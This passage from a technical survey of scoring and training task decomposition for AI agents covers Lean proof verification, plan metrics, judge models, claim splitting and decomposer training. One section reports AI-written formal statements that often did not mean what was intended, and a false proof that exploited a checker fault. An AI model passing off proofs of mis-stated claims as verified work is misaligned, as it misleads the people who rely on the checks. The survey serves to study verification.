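Splitting the work this finely led to a lot of repetition, because agents proved each statement in isolation. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Compiling everything from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

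Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, assuming the lemmas it used were true, so the platform's "Proved" mark did not yet confirm the proof as a whole. Two lemmas that relied on each other, for example, could both have passed without either being established. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as one project. That build would have failed if any proof had been missing, or if the theorem had depended on anything except Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

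### From software tests to proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied the same kind of checking to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to because the proof checker verifies them.

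The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a stated limit, not only the ones somebody tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

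Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. This guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. It doesn't ensure correct answers, though, so a currency library that treated every yen as a euro could still pass if it never crashed.

### Proving something other than what was meant

A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about n, because no such number exists. A missing condition or wrong definition can be harder to notice.

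Such mistakes seem to be common when AI systems write the statements. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements matched their intended meaning. To catch these mistakes, they have a separate agent translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and a person compares the translation with the source. In one example, the translation showed that a statement covered the case n = 0, which the author might not have meant to include. The method still depends on the person noticing the difference, and on the agent translating what is written instead of what it expects to find.

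Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case in this respect. Its statement is one line long, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A statement of what a whole piece of software should do can run to many pages and have no accepted version to compare it with.

The checking software can have faults too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny false proof of the same theorem, and Lean appeared to accept it. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one function for cutting up text gave a different result when compiled than it should have under its mathematical definition. That made it possible to prove that an empty piece of text was not empty, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The fault was not in Lean's core, and Lean's developers fixed it within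 days. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one stating that the compiler's results are correct. Anthropic's build rejected extra axioms, so this false proof would not have worked there.

The parts of a correct proof can also be weaker than their names suggest. The Fermat proof includes results named after famous theorems by Ribet and Mazur, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. This doesn't weaken the final theorem, and Lean would reject any proof that used one of these results where it needed the general version. A mathematician who cited one by name in an ordinary paper would get no such warning, and the project's documentation tells readers not to do this.

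## Scoring a decomposition by its form

Lean rejects a decomposition if its lemmas don't establish the theorem. Most tasks have no such checker, so judging a plan before running it requires looking at its form: which subtasks it contains, how they depend on one another, and what it leaves out.

This is hard partly because a task can have many good decompositions. An agent could handle the price task one product at a time, or do all ten searches before reading any page. The choice of decomposition can also affect what a test finds. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) used decompositions to locate the reasoning steps at which small models fail. When the analysis was repeated on one set of problems with a different model dividing them, an average of 3.7 of the five most common failure points stayed the same.

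Few tasks have a reference decomposition, one that experts have written or approved. A wrong final result also doesn't show which step failed. If the agent reports the wrong median price, the plan may have left out sales tax, a solver may have misread a page, or the step that combines the results may have averaged the wrong two amounts.

An and colleagues narrow this down by giving a model the correct answers to the first steps, adding one at a time until it gets the final answer right. On one kind of scheduling problem, a 2-billion-parameter model was still wrong about a quarter of the time when it had every answer but the last. The method needs correct intermediate answers, which nobody has for a new task.

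### Comparing a plan with a reference

*TaskBench* (2023), an early test of how well language models plan with tools, compares a model's plan with a reference graph. Each node in the graph is a tool, and each edge connects a tool to one that uses its output. *Node F1* measures whether the plan has the right tools, and *edge F1* whether it has the right connections. Both use the same formula:

F1 = 2 × (items in both) / (items in the plan + items in the reference)

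A score of 1 means that the plan and the reference match, and 0 means that they share nothing.

Suppose the reference for the price task has five kinds of step (search, read, convert, sort and average), connected in that order by four edges. A plan that omits the convert step shares four nodes with the reference, so its node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5), or 0.89. It shares only two edges, because the missing step breaks the connections on both sides, so its edge F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 0.57. For all the models in *TaskBench*, edge F1 was about 20 points below node F1. *TaskBench* concludes that relationships between tools are harder to understand than the tools themselves. But some of the gap would appear even if they weren't, because a wrong node also makes its edges wrong.

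A plan that merges reading and converting into one step, "find the price in euros", would work, but it shares only three nodes and one edge with the reference, so its node F1 is 0.67 and its edge F1 is 0.29. Both scores are lower than those of the plan that takes the median of a mixture of yen, dollars and euros.

Later measures are more tolerant, or at least more detailed. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) counts the changes needed to turn a plan into the reference plan, and penalizes the omission of important tools more heavily. *PDE-Agent* (2025), on agents that solve differential equations, compares the order of execution and the longest chain of dependencies, among other things, and separately reports whether the agents completed the task. Both papers base a tool's importance on its position in a graph of tools, not on how much the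 result would suffer without it. For example, currency conversion is one step among many, but omitting it makes the median wrong.

*Raven* (2026) avoids penalising small differences by merging steps before it compares them. Its benchmark has 140 tasks, in which a planner assigns work to specialists in areas such as research and coding. The scoring software merges each specialist's steps into a single node, then calculates F1. A plan with five research steps can therefore score the same as a plan with two. This reasonably tests whether the planner chose the right specialists in the right order, but it can't show whether five research steps were better than two.

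### A structural score when every answer is right

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scores the structure of a decomposition as well as the correctness of the final answer. The researchers used 20 arithmetic problems of the form (3 + 5) × (10 − 6), for which the reference decomposition has three steps, with the results 8, 4 and 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each problem once with a plan and once in a single step. The structural score, *delegation fidelity*, is the share of the reference results that appear in the model's decomposition.

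Fidelity was 1.00 for the divided answers and 0.37 for the undivided ones, but all 40 final answers were right. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of fidelity, because a model that writes only "32" has given one of the three reference results and scores 0.33. So the gap mostly shows that the model wrote down intermediate results when it had to make a plan and usually didn't when it answered in one step.

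No run failed, so the experiment can't show whether fidelity predicts correctness. Testing that would require harder problems, on which only some plans lead to correct answers.

The score can still help someone who needs the structure itself. Chen and colleagues point out that an undivided answer can be right but leave a planner with nothing to delegate, audit or recover from.

But visible intermediate results help a model recover from errors only if something can check them. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted errors in a chain of calculations and told the model to correct anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the hidden errors when it also received a trusted value for the preceding step, and from 8% when it didn't. Until someone shows that plans with higher fidelity succeed more often, it makes sense to treat fidelity as a measure of how easy the work is to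 inspect, not of how good the result is likely to be.

### Measuring properties without a reference

Some measures don't need a reference decomposition. They include coverage of the task's requirements, redundancy (how much the subtasks repeat one another), and independence (how many subtasks solvers can do without waiting for other results). Another is granularity, which can be as simple as the number of subtasks.

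An and colleagues test coverage by reconstruction. A model receives the steps and their answers, but not the original question or the final answer, and has to work out the final answer. If an essential step is missing, it shouldn't be able to. They calculate two scores:

coverage = problems whose final answer the model rebuilds / all problems

redundancy = identical pairs of intermediate answers / all intermediate answers

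In one of their examples, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The decomposition's five steps have the answers 16, 13, 9, 9 and 18. The 9 appears twice because one step subtracts the eggs used for baking and the next gives the number left. One identical pair among five answers is 20% redundancy.

Over whole sets of problems, the scores looked much better than that.

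| Problems | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time arithmetic | 99.1% | 8.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| Hard competition mathematics | 99.3% | 6.0% |

The reconstruction test checks whether the parts are enough to rebuild the answer, without requiring them to match anyone's preferred plan. However, it needs a known final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt the answers, and it may be strong enough to fill in a missing step by itself. An and colleagues also discarded problems if the model that wrote the steps couldn't use them to reach the right answer. This removed 551 of the 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and the remaining problems were probably easier to divide.

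The redundancy score is cruder. It would count two products that both cost €49 as a repetition, but not two searches for the same product that returned different pages.

A decomposition can also have high coverage and still not help the solver much. An and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on date and time problems that the models had got wrong but could solve when given some of the intermediate answers. When the researchers kept the wording of the steps but replaced the intermediate answers with placeholders, the models solved only about 12% of the problems, so the correct answers helped these small models far more than the outline did.

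### Scoring the task before dividing it

A system can also score the task to decide whether to divide it at all. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, do this in a framework for running agents on small models. They rate five features of the user's request from 0 to 10 and combine them into a complexity score:

C = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning

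The system divides the task only if C is at least 7. The ratings come from simple rules. Each question, conjunction, numbered item or semicolon adds two points to the requirements rating, up to ten. A request that contains "list" gets 3 for reasoning, and one that contains "design" gets 9.

Suppose a user writes, "Report the median price, in euros, of the ten products in this file." The request has 13 words, which gives it 2 for length. It might get 2 for requirements, 2.5 for belonging to one domain and 3 for reasoning. Even with the full 10 for tools, C is 3.9. If the user types the products as a numbered list instead, length might rise to 4 and requirements to 10, which makes C 6.2. The formatting raises the score by more than two points for the same work. Both scores are below 7, so the system wouldn't split the task, even though it has ten independent parts.

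The rules still help on average. When Srivastava and colleagues removed this routing step, mean accuracy on 13 benchmarks fell by 3.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Two plans for the price task

Scoring two plans by hand shows how much these measures depend on who applies them. Suppose the buyer has six requirements: a price for every product, the right model on each page, amounts in euros, consistent treatment of sales tax, no product counted twice, and a correctly calculated median.

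Plan A is the original list of 32 steps: ten searches, ten readings, ten conversions, a sort and an average. Plan B has 12 subtasks. One solver first checks the product list for duplicates and decides how to treat tax. Ten solvers then each find one product's price in euros using that tax rule, and a last solver calculates the median.

If six prices are already in euros and Plan A converts them anyway, six of its answers repeat the price read in the step before. The measure of independence is the number of pairs of subtasks in which neither depends on the other, even indirectly. Plan A has 496 pairs, of which 91 are dependent: 30 within the work on single products, 60 between that work and the last two steps, and one between the sort and the average. Plan B has 66 pairs, of which 21 are dependent.

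| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity (number of subtasks) | 32 | 12 |
| Coverage | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Redundancy | 6 of 32 (19%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Independent pairs | 405 of 496 (82%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

Plan B is better for this buyer, mainly because Plan A could mix prices with and without tax or count a product twice. But the coverage score reflects this only because the list of requirements includes tax and duplicates. If nobody had thought to include them, each plan would cover three of the remaining four requirements and score 75%.

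Both plans let ten solvers work at the same time. Plan A has a larger share of independent pairs only because it splits the work on each product into three, so its lead on independence means little. The number of subtasks doesn't determine which plan is better either, because Plan B needs fewer calls but Plan A makes it easier to tell whether an error came from the reading or the conversion. Which of these matters more depends on how often the solver makes mistakes and how much work the checks take, and neither is in the table.

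### Language models as judges

A language model can judge properties that are hard to count, such as whether the subtasks are a sensible size. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PCTD*, used model judges to score a system that divides phone users' requests into subtasks so an assistant can find the right tool for each. Three models from different companies scored 300 examples of familiar kinds and 300 that involved unfamiliar tools. Half of the overall score was for how well the system rewrote the request, and half was for the decomposition. Within the decomposition score, subtask size counted for 50%, completeness for 30% and logical consistency for 20%.

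With these weights, a decomposition can score well despite a serious omission. Suppose it leaves out something essential and gets 1 out of 5 for completeness, but 5 for everything else. Its decomposition score is 3.8 and its overall score is 4.4, slightly above the 4.37 average of the best system in the comparison. A judge would probably deduct marks for the omission under other headings too, but the formula doesn't require it.

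The judges also gave the leading systems nearly the same scores. On unfamiliar tools, Zhao and colleagues' system scored 4.37 and ChatGPT-5.0 scored 4.34. A difference of 0.03 on a five-point scale doesn't mean much unless the judges' scores are known to match people's closely. The three judges may also share a bias, such as one towards neat lists.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, give their judge a stricter checklist for fact-checking, where a decomposer splits text into single claims. The judge gives a claim zero if it isn't one complete statement that someone could verify. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the claim names things clearly, keeps important qualifications, adds nothing new and would help a reader find evidence. But the judge scores each claim separately, so the checklist doesn't penalise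 a decomposer for leaving a fact out.

### Splitting text into claims

Fact-checking has the most developed measures of decomposition, probably because its tasks are small and people mostly agree on how to divide them. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT each split the same 277 sentences into claims. They produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, with nearly the same wording. ChatGPT produced more claims than people for 48 sentences and fewer for 18.

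*FActScore* (2023) introduced a measure that much of this work builds on. A model splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia. The score for a text is

number of supported facts / total number of facts

A biography with eight supported facts out of ten scores 80%. The score measures precision, not recall, so a biography that contains only a birth date can score 100%. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

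The score depends on the decomposer as well as the text. If the decomposer adds ten trivial facts to the biography, such as that 1998 was a year, the score rises from 80% to 90%. It can also raise the score by accidentally correcting a false date while rewriting a sentence.

For this reason, Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores the decomposition itself. All three of his measures use a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another:

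- Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, express everything in the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports, whether or not the text is true.
- Semantic entropy measures how varied the claims are. The classifier puts claims that overlap in the same group, and if P(C) is the share of claims in group C, the entropy is −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

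Four claims with different meanings have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If two of the four mean the same thing, the entropy falls to 1.04. A text that the decomposer returns undivided has an entropy of zero, even though it is perfectly complete and correct.

Entropy keeps rising as a decomposer adds unrelated claims, so high entropy isn't good by itself. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, at 2.62, but only 24% completeness and 11% correctness. Huang's own largest model had an entropy of 0.28, with 94% completeness and 99% correctness. Entropy also has no upper limit, so it can't be used to tell when a decomposer has divided a text enough.

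The classifier is another weak point, because it may be less reliable on text that doesn't resemble its training examples. It was right on 99% of the test examples that Huang generated the same way as its training data. On MultiNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was right only 72% of the time, while the other models he tested scored between 81% and 94%.

### What people think of the claims

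Magomere and colleagues had people judge the claims, using five criteria:

- Verifiability: someone could check the claim against a reliable source.
- Coherence: the claim keeps the meaning of the original sentence, including relationships such as cause and time.
- Clarity: the claim makes sense by itself and isn't trivial.
- Completeness: the claims together include every checkable fact in the sentence.
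- Uniqueness: no claim repeats another.

The researchers split 25 language model responses using four methods, which gave 429 sentences to annotate. Three of the researchers judged the results by majority vote, without knowing which method had produced them.

All three annotators gave the same answer between 74% and 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. They agreed most on uniqueness. For completeness they agreed 81% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So even for single sentences, trained people often disagreed about whether something was missing. Agreeing on whether a plan for a large project is complete would probably be harder.

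The annotations also show why a single criterion isn't enough. The prompt from *FActScore* did as well as the best methods on completeness but scored almost zero on uniqueness, because it produced many overlapping claims. Magomere and colleagues' own method did well on all five criteria, but the annotators had helped to build it, although they couldn't see which results came from it.

With a good decomposer, the remaining flaws may have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 decompositions. Eleven had problems, mostly slight changes of meaning or claims that needed further splitting, and none left anything out. Correcting the flawed ones changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

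### When splitting claims helps and when it harms

Well-formed claims don't necessarily make fact-checking more accurate. Huang compared the accuracy of seven automatic checkers on whole claims and on the parts his own model produced. All seven were less accurate on the parts, and the best one fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. The figures for whole claims come from *MiniCheck* (2024), which also reports results for parts written by GPT-4. On those parts, three checkers improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed when GPT-4 did the checking itself. Splitting made the checks two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

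Huang attributes the losses to the rule for combining the results, which accepts a claim only if the checker accepts every part. Such a rule rejects more true claims as the number of parts grows, as with Ought's claim trees.

Other studies have found that splitting can help or hurt. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites an earlier system, ProgramFC, that checked complex claims more accurately after splitting them. It also cites *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) for the harm that too much splitting can do. Magomere and colleagues reproduce some of the figures from *Decomposition Dilemmas* for two ways of splitting chatbot responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported responses, so guessing gets about 50%.

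| Responses | Splitting method | Claims per response | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM (ChatGPT) | *FActScore* | 8.9 | 53.9% |
| FELM (ChatGPT) | VeriScore | 6.7 | 59.6% |
| BingChat (Microsoft Copilot) | *FActScore* | 72.6 | 50.2% |
| BingChat (Microsoft Copilot) | VeriScore | 28.0 | 52.2% |

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It produced fewer claims and did better on both sets, although the *FActScore* method scored higher on another common measure, macro-F1, for the longer Copilot responses. With 73 claims per response, balanced accuracy was no better than guessing.

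As Magomere and colleagues summarise it, the explanation is that splitting adds noise. A decomposer can cut a statement into fragments that mean little separately, or separate a pronoun like "he" from the name it refers to. The search then returns the wrong evidence, and the checker tests the claim against that evidence.

Too little splitting causes a different problem. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes a method that splits a text only when this seems likely to help the checker. When Magomere and colleagues tried it on the Copilot responses, it produced fewer than two claims per response. The checker then recognised 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A search based on a whole long response is unlikely to find the evidence against one false detail among many true statements.

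The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* measures size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and a claim with four has size 2. Some checkers did best on claims with more than one fact. A score that always favors smaller parts would rank the wrong decomposition highest for those checkers.

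According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each smaller claim came with evidence specific to it. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting often didn't help and sometimes did harm. In the price task, this would be like asking ten solvers for one price each but giving them all the same ten pages.

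## Scoring a decomposition by its results and training on that score

The previous section covered ways to score a plan without running it. Another approach is to run the plan and judge the results. By this standard, a decomposition is good if the available solvers and checkers can finish the task correctly while using few resources in total.

The same split can then be good for one solver and bad for another. Suppose a small model has to read a product's price and convert it to euros. It gets the right answer 30% of the time when it does both in one call, but gets each step right 95% of the time in a separate call. With a perfect check after every call and a retry after every failure, it needs 3.3 calls on average for the undivided job and 2.1 for the divided one. A larger model might be right 98% of the time in one call and 99% of the time on each separate step, so it would need about one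 call for the undivided job and two for the divided one.

### A definition based on cost

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea for people planning routes. In its example, someone walking from work to the post office first heads for a familiar café, which may be slightly out of the way but makes the route easier to plan.

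In the formal version, a decomposition is a set Z of places that the planner can use as subgoals. The value of going from place s to subgoal z is

R(s, z) = −(expected length of the route + expected time spent planning it)

The planner then picks the best chain of subgoals. If V(s) is the value of reaching the goal from s, and V is zero at the goal itself, then

V(s) = the largest value of R(s, z) + V(z), where z is any place in Z or the goal

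The value of the set Z is the average of V over all the trips someone might have to make, weighted by how often each comes up. The best decomposition is the set with the highest value.

Suppose every junction offers three ways on, and a planner finds an eight-step route by considering all 3⁸, or 6,561, possible routes. If the planner uses a café halfway as a subgoal, it considers only 81 routes for each half, or 162 in all. If each route considered and each step walked lowers the value of the trip by 1, the café raises that value from −6,569 to −170. Even a café that makes the trip two steps longer gives −496, still far better than no subgoal. But someone who already knows the way has nothing to plan, so that two-step detour lowers the value from −8 to −10.

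Correa and colleagues compared four planning algorithms and found that the best subgoals change with the algorithm. They also asked 806 people to choose subgoals on 30 maps. The definition that takes planning effort into account fitted people's choices better than other theories of what an ideal planner would do. A simple rule fitted even better, which was to choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. The definition helps explain why that rule works.

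The definition leaves out errors because these planners differ in speed and route length but don't arrive at the wrong place. An agent's subtasks can fail, so a score for its decomposition also has to count checks, retries and any harm from a wrong result that nobody catches.

### Dividing a program so that people can repair it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured results with people as the solvers. GPT-4 had written programs for contest problems, and many of them were wrong. The researchers wanted to divide each faulty program into functions that would make it easier to repair. They scored a division by its *assistive value*:

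assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed after t minutes of repair) dt

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and a programmer has an hour to work on it. If the programmer fixes it completely in 10 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. Taking 40 minutes lowers the value to 36, and making no progress lowers it to 24.

Wen and colleagues recruited 30 student programmers, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six medalists from national or international contests. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. The participants repaired programs that language models had divided in different ways, then explained what had helped or hindered them.

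The researchers picked pairs of divisions with very different assistive values and used them as examples in GPT-4's prompts, without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 then predicted what a programmer would criticise about a division, rewrote the division to address the criticism, and ranked the rewritten versions to select one. The system rejected any version whose outputs on the test cases differed from the original program's, so that dividing a program couldn't accidentally fix it.

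On 30 new problems, experts fully repaired 56.7% of the undivided programs and 90% of the divided ones. Non-experts went from 30% to 63.3%, slightly above the experts' rate on undivided programs. With divided programs, non-experts also reached a 68% test pass rate in 12 minutes instead of 40. Dividing the programs helped little on problems that were already quick to repair.

Many of the useful divisions put special cases into their own functions. In one program, two such functions led programmers to notice that a third special case was missing. This is similar to checking coverage, but they found the gap during the repair, without anyone having to list the requirements first.

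People who judged by intuition which of two divisions would have the higher assistive value were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of repairs, and GPT-4 did better. This is a good reason to measure results instead of asking people whether a plan looks sensible.

The same divisions helped GPT-4 judge its own programs. On one set of problems, its score for telling right programs from wrong ones rose from 26.7% to 62.5%. The divisions helped less with repairs, where the share of fully correct programs rose only from 6.3% to 12.5%.

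Measuring assistive value takes hours of skilled work, so later projects have replaced the programmer with a model. Mai and colleagues proposed a planner that would learn to write subtasks for a weaker model (also described on their project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*). Others have since trained decomposers on the results of their decompositions.

### Learning to divide by imitating an expert

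Results can train a decomposer in two ways. Researchers can keep the decompositions that worked and train a model to imitate them, or they can use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high reward. Iterated amplification, the 2018 method that inspired much of this work, uses neither, because Christiano and colleagues designed it for tasks whose final answers nobody can score. It has four parts, which run at the same time:

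1. An expert answers a question by asking subquestions, getting answers from the current model, and combining them.
2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's subquestions and combinations.
3. The imitator and the current model together answer many more questions.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

At first, the model's answers are random, so it learns only what the expert can answer alone. The model's new answers then help the expert with slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next.

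One of the five test tasks was to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. To find where 20 repeats take the item in position 5, the expert asks where 10 repeats take it. If the answer is position 41, the expert then asks where 10 repeats take the item in position 41. A model that has learned to answer questions about 10 repeats can therefore help produce training data for 20.

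The expert in these experiments was a program that divided each task in a fixed way. The imitator needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

That saving depends on questions being much simpler to divide than to answer. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, and the experiments didn't test whether people can divide such tasks. The imitator also learns to divide questions the way the expert does and isn't trained to find a better way. The finished model answers directly, so it doesn't produce separate parts that someone could check.

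### Training against a fixed solver

In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer on how well a particular solver could use its subgoals. The system has to find a program that turns a few given inputs into the given outputs. For example, to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], a program can subtract 2 from every number, keep the positive results and double them. The decomposer predicts the list the next step should produce, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The solver, a separate model, then writes the operation for that step.

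Earlier systems trained the decomposer to imitate the steps of a reference program, but a close imitation can be useless. For example, the list [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the reference in three of five places, but no single operation in the programming language can produce it, because the input contains two 1s and the operation would have to turn one into 0 and the other into −1.

Zenkner and colleagues kept the imitation training and added a reward from the solver, whose weights they froze. At each training step, the decomposer produces its most likely subgoal and another sampled at random. The reward for each is essentially the logarithm of the probability that the solver assigns to the correct operation when given that subgoal. If that probability is 60% with the sampled subgoal and 20% with the most likely one, the rewards differ by ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about 1.1, so training makes the sampled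 subgoal more likely.

The table shows the results for two sets of list-processing tasks.

| Tasks | Training of the decomposer | Subgoals that match the reference | Steps the solver gets right | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | Imitation only | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Deepcoder | Imitation and solver's reward | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Lambdabeam | Imitation only | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
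| Lambdabeam | Imitation and solver's reward | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

The decomposer trained with the solver's reward matched the reference less than half as often but solved more tasks. A score that measures agreement with a reference, such as node F1, could therefore give a higher rank to the decomposer that solved fewer tasks.

The solver completed 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks when it received the exact reference subgoals, far more than with either decomposer. Imitation therefore probably did worse mainly because, when its subgoals were slightly wrong, they were often unusable. About 63 of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks, however, were solvable with the trained decomposer's subgoals but not with the reference ones, and fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program.

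The solver's reward was not enough without imitation. The share of subgoals that matched the reference fell to between 2% and 9%. The solver could still recover more than half of the correct operations during training, but the system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. The decomposer had found subgoals that happened to work with this solver on the training tasks but were of little use elsewhere.

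Zenkner and colleagues also tested string-editing tasks in which the order of the steps is fixed. Both decomposers solved 94.1% of them, which suggests that the reward helps the decomposer choose between possible splits and can't help when there is only one. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights language model from 2024, the added reward raised the number of solved tasks from 61 to 69 out of 200. That was a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

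A decomposer trained this way suits one solver and has to be retrained if the solver is replaced. Each reward also covers only one step of the reference program, so the decomposer never learns whether larger or smaller steps would work better.

### Learning from splits that worked

In *LAGO*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler method of imitating successful decompositions. LAGO's planner divides a task among specialised agents and saves successful decompositions in a library for later tasks. Most of the experiments used models with frozen weights. LAGO fixed 60.3% of 150 software bugs, compared with 57.3% for the better of two other systems running the same model. With 150 tasks, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

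In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained only the planner, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, on examples that were well divided and had led to a successful result. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the subtasks. With the trained planner, the system solved 20 of 50 harder software tasks, compared with 17 both for the system before training and for a single DeepSeek agent.

Training improved the results on five tasks and worsened them on two. Most of the improvements were on tasks where the untrained planner had left out a check or combined separate concerns in one broad subtask. On the two tasks with worse results, the new subtasks were so narrow that the solver missed unusual cases a broader subtask would have covered. Seven changed results are too few to show that training helped overall, but the two worse results are examples of splitting a task too finely.

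The choice of model mattered more than the training. LAGO solved 25 of the 50 tasks with DeepSeek as both planner and solver. With the small Qwen model in both roles, it solved two before training and three after, so better planning couldn't make up for a weak solver.

### Rewarding each completed subtask

Subtasks can also help train the solver. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used them to address a problem with learning long tasks. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If a solver succeeds on 5% of attempts and gets eight attempts, all eight fail about 66% of the time. They then all earn zero, so the solver learns nothing from them.

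In Explorer-Zero, one model explores a simulated environment, carries out a task it chose and records the state of the environment after each meaningful subtask. A second model, the solver, then attempts the task. The solver earns 1 if it reaches the right final state, and otherwise earns the fraction of recorded subtasks it completed. Software compares the states, and nobody has to write the tasks or judge the results.

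The table compares training on the final result alone with training that also uses subtasks. The figures are success rates on separate test tasks. The AppWorld model had 30 billion parameters and the other two had 4 billion.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Final result only | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments described in text | 24.7% | 42.9% |
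| AppWorld | Work across everyday apps | 45.8% | 59.7% |

On AppWorld, training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%, only three points more. Subtasks helped most on complicated tasks and had little consistent benefit on simple ones.

The subtasks changed both the reward and the kind of task the exploring model invented, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Liu and colleagues did find that by the end of training, about 22% of attempts received no reward with subtasks, compared with 39% without. They reported no harm from finer splitting, but the exploring model was recording only 2.3 subtasks per task on average by then, so the experiment didn't test very fine splits.

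### Models that learn to direct other models

An orchestrator has to choose how to divide a task and which agent does each subtask. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters to write instructions for a group of more powerful models and decide how they should communicate. Under its direction, the group did better than any of its members alone on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of this gain may come from picking the right model for each question rather than from dividing the questions well.

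Several projects from 2026 also take cost into account. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the reward is the score for the task minus a charge for each call to a worker:

reward = task score − λ × total cost of the calls

Here λ sets the weight of the cost term. Suppose success scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.02 after multiplying by λ. A plan with ten calls and an 80% chance of success then scores 0.6 on average, while one with two calls and a 70% chance scores 0.66. Correa and colleagues describe the same trade-off, but the builder has to decide what a correct result is worth. *E³-Orch* (2026) adds a reward for well-formed, executable plans, which brings back scoring a plan's form alongside its results.

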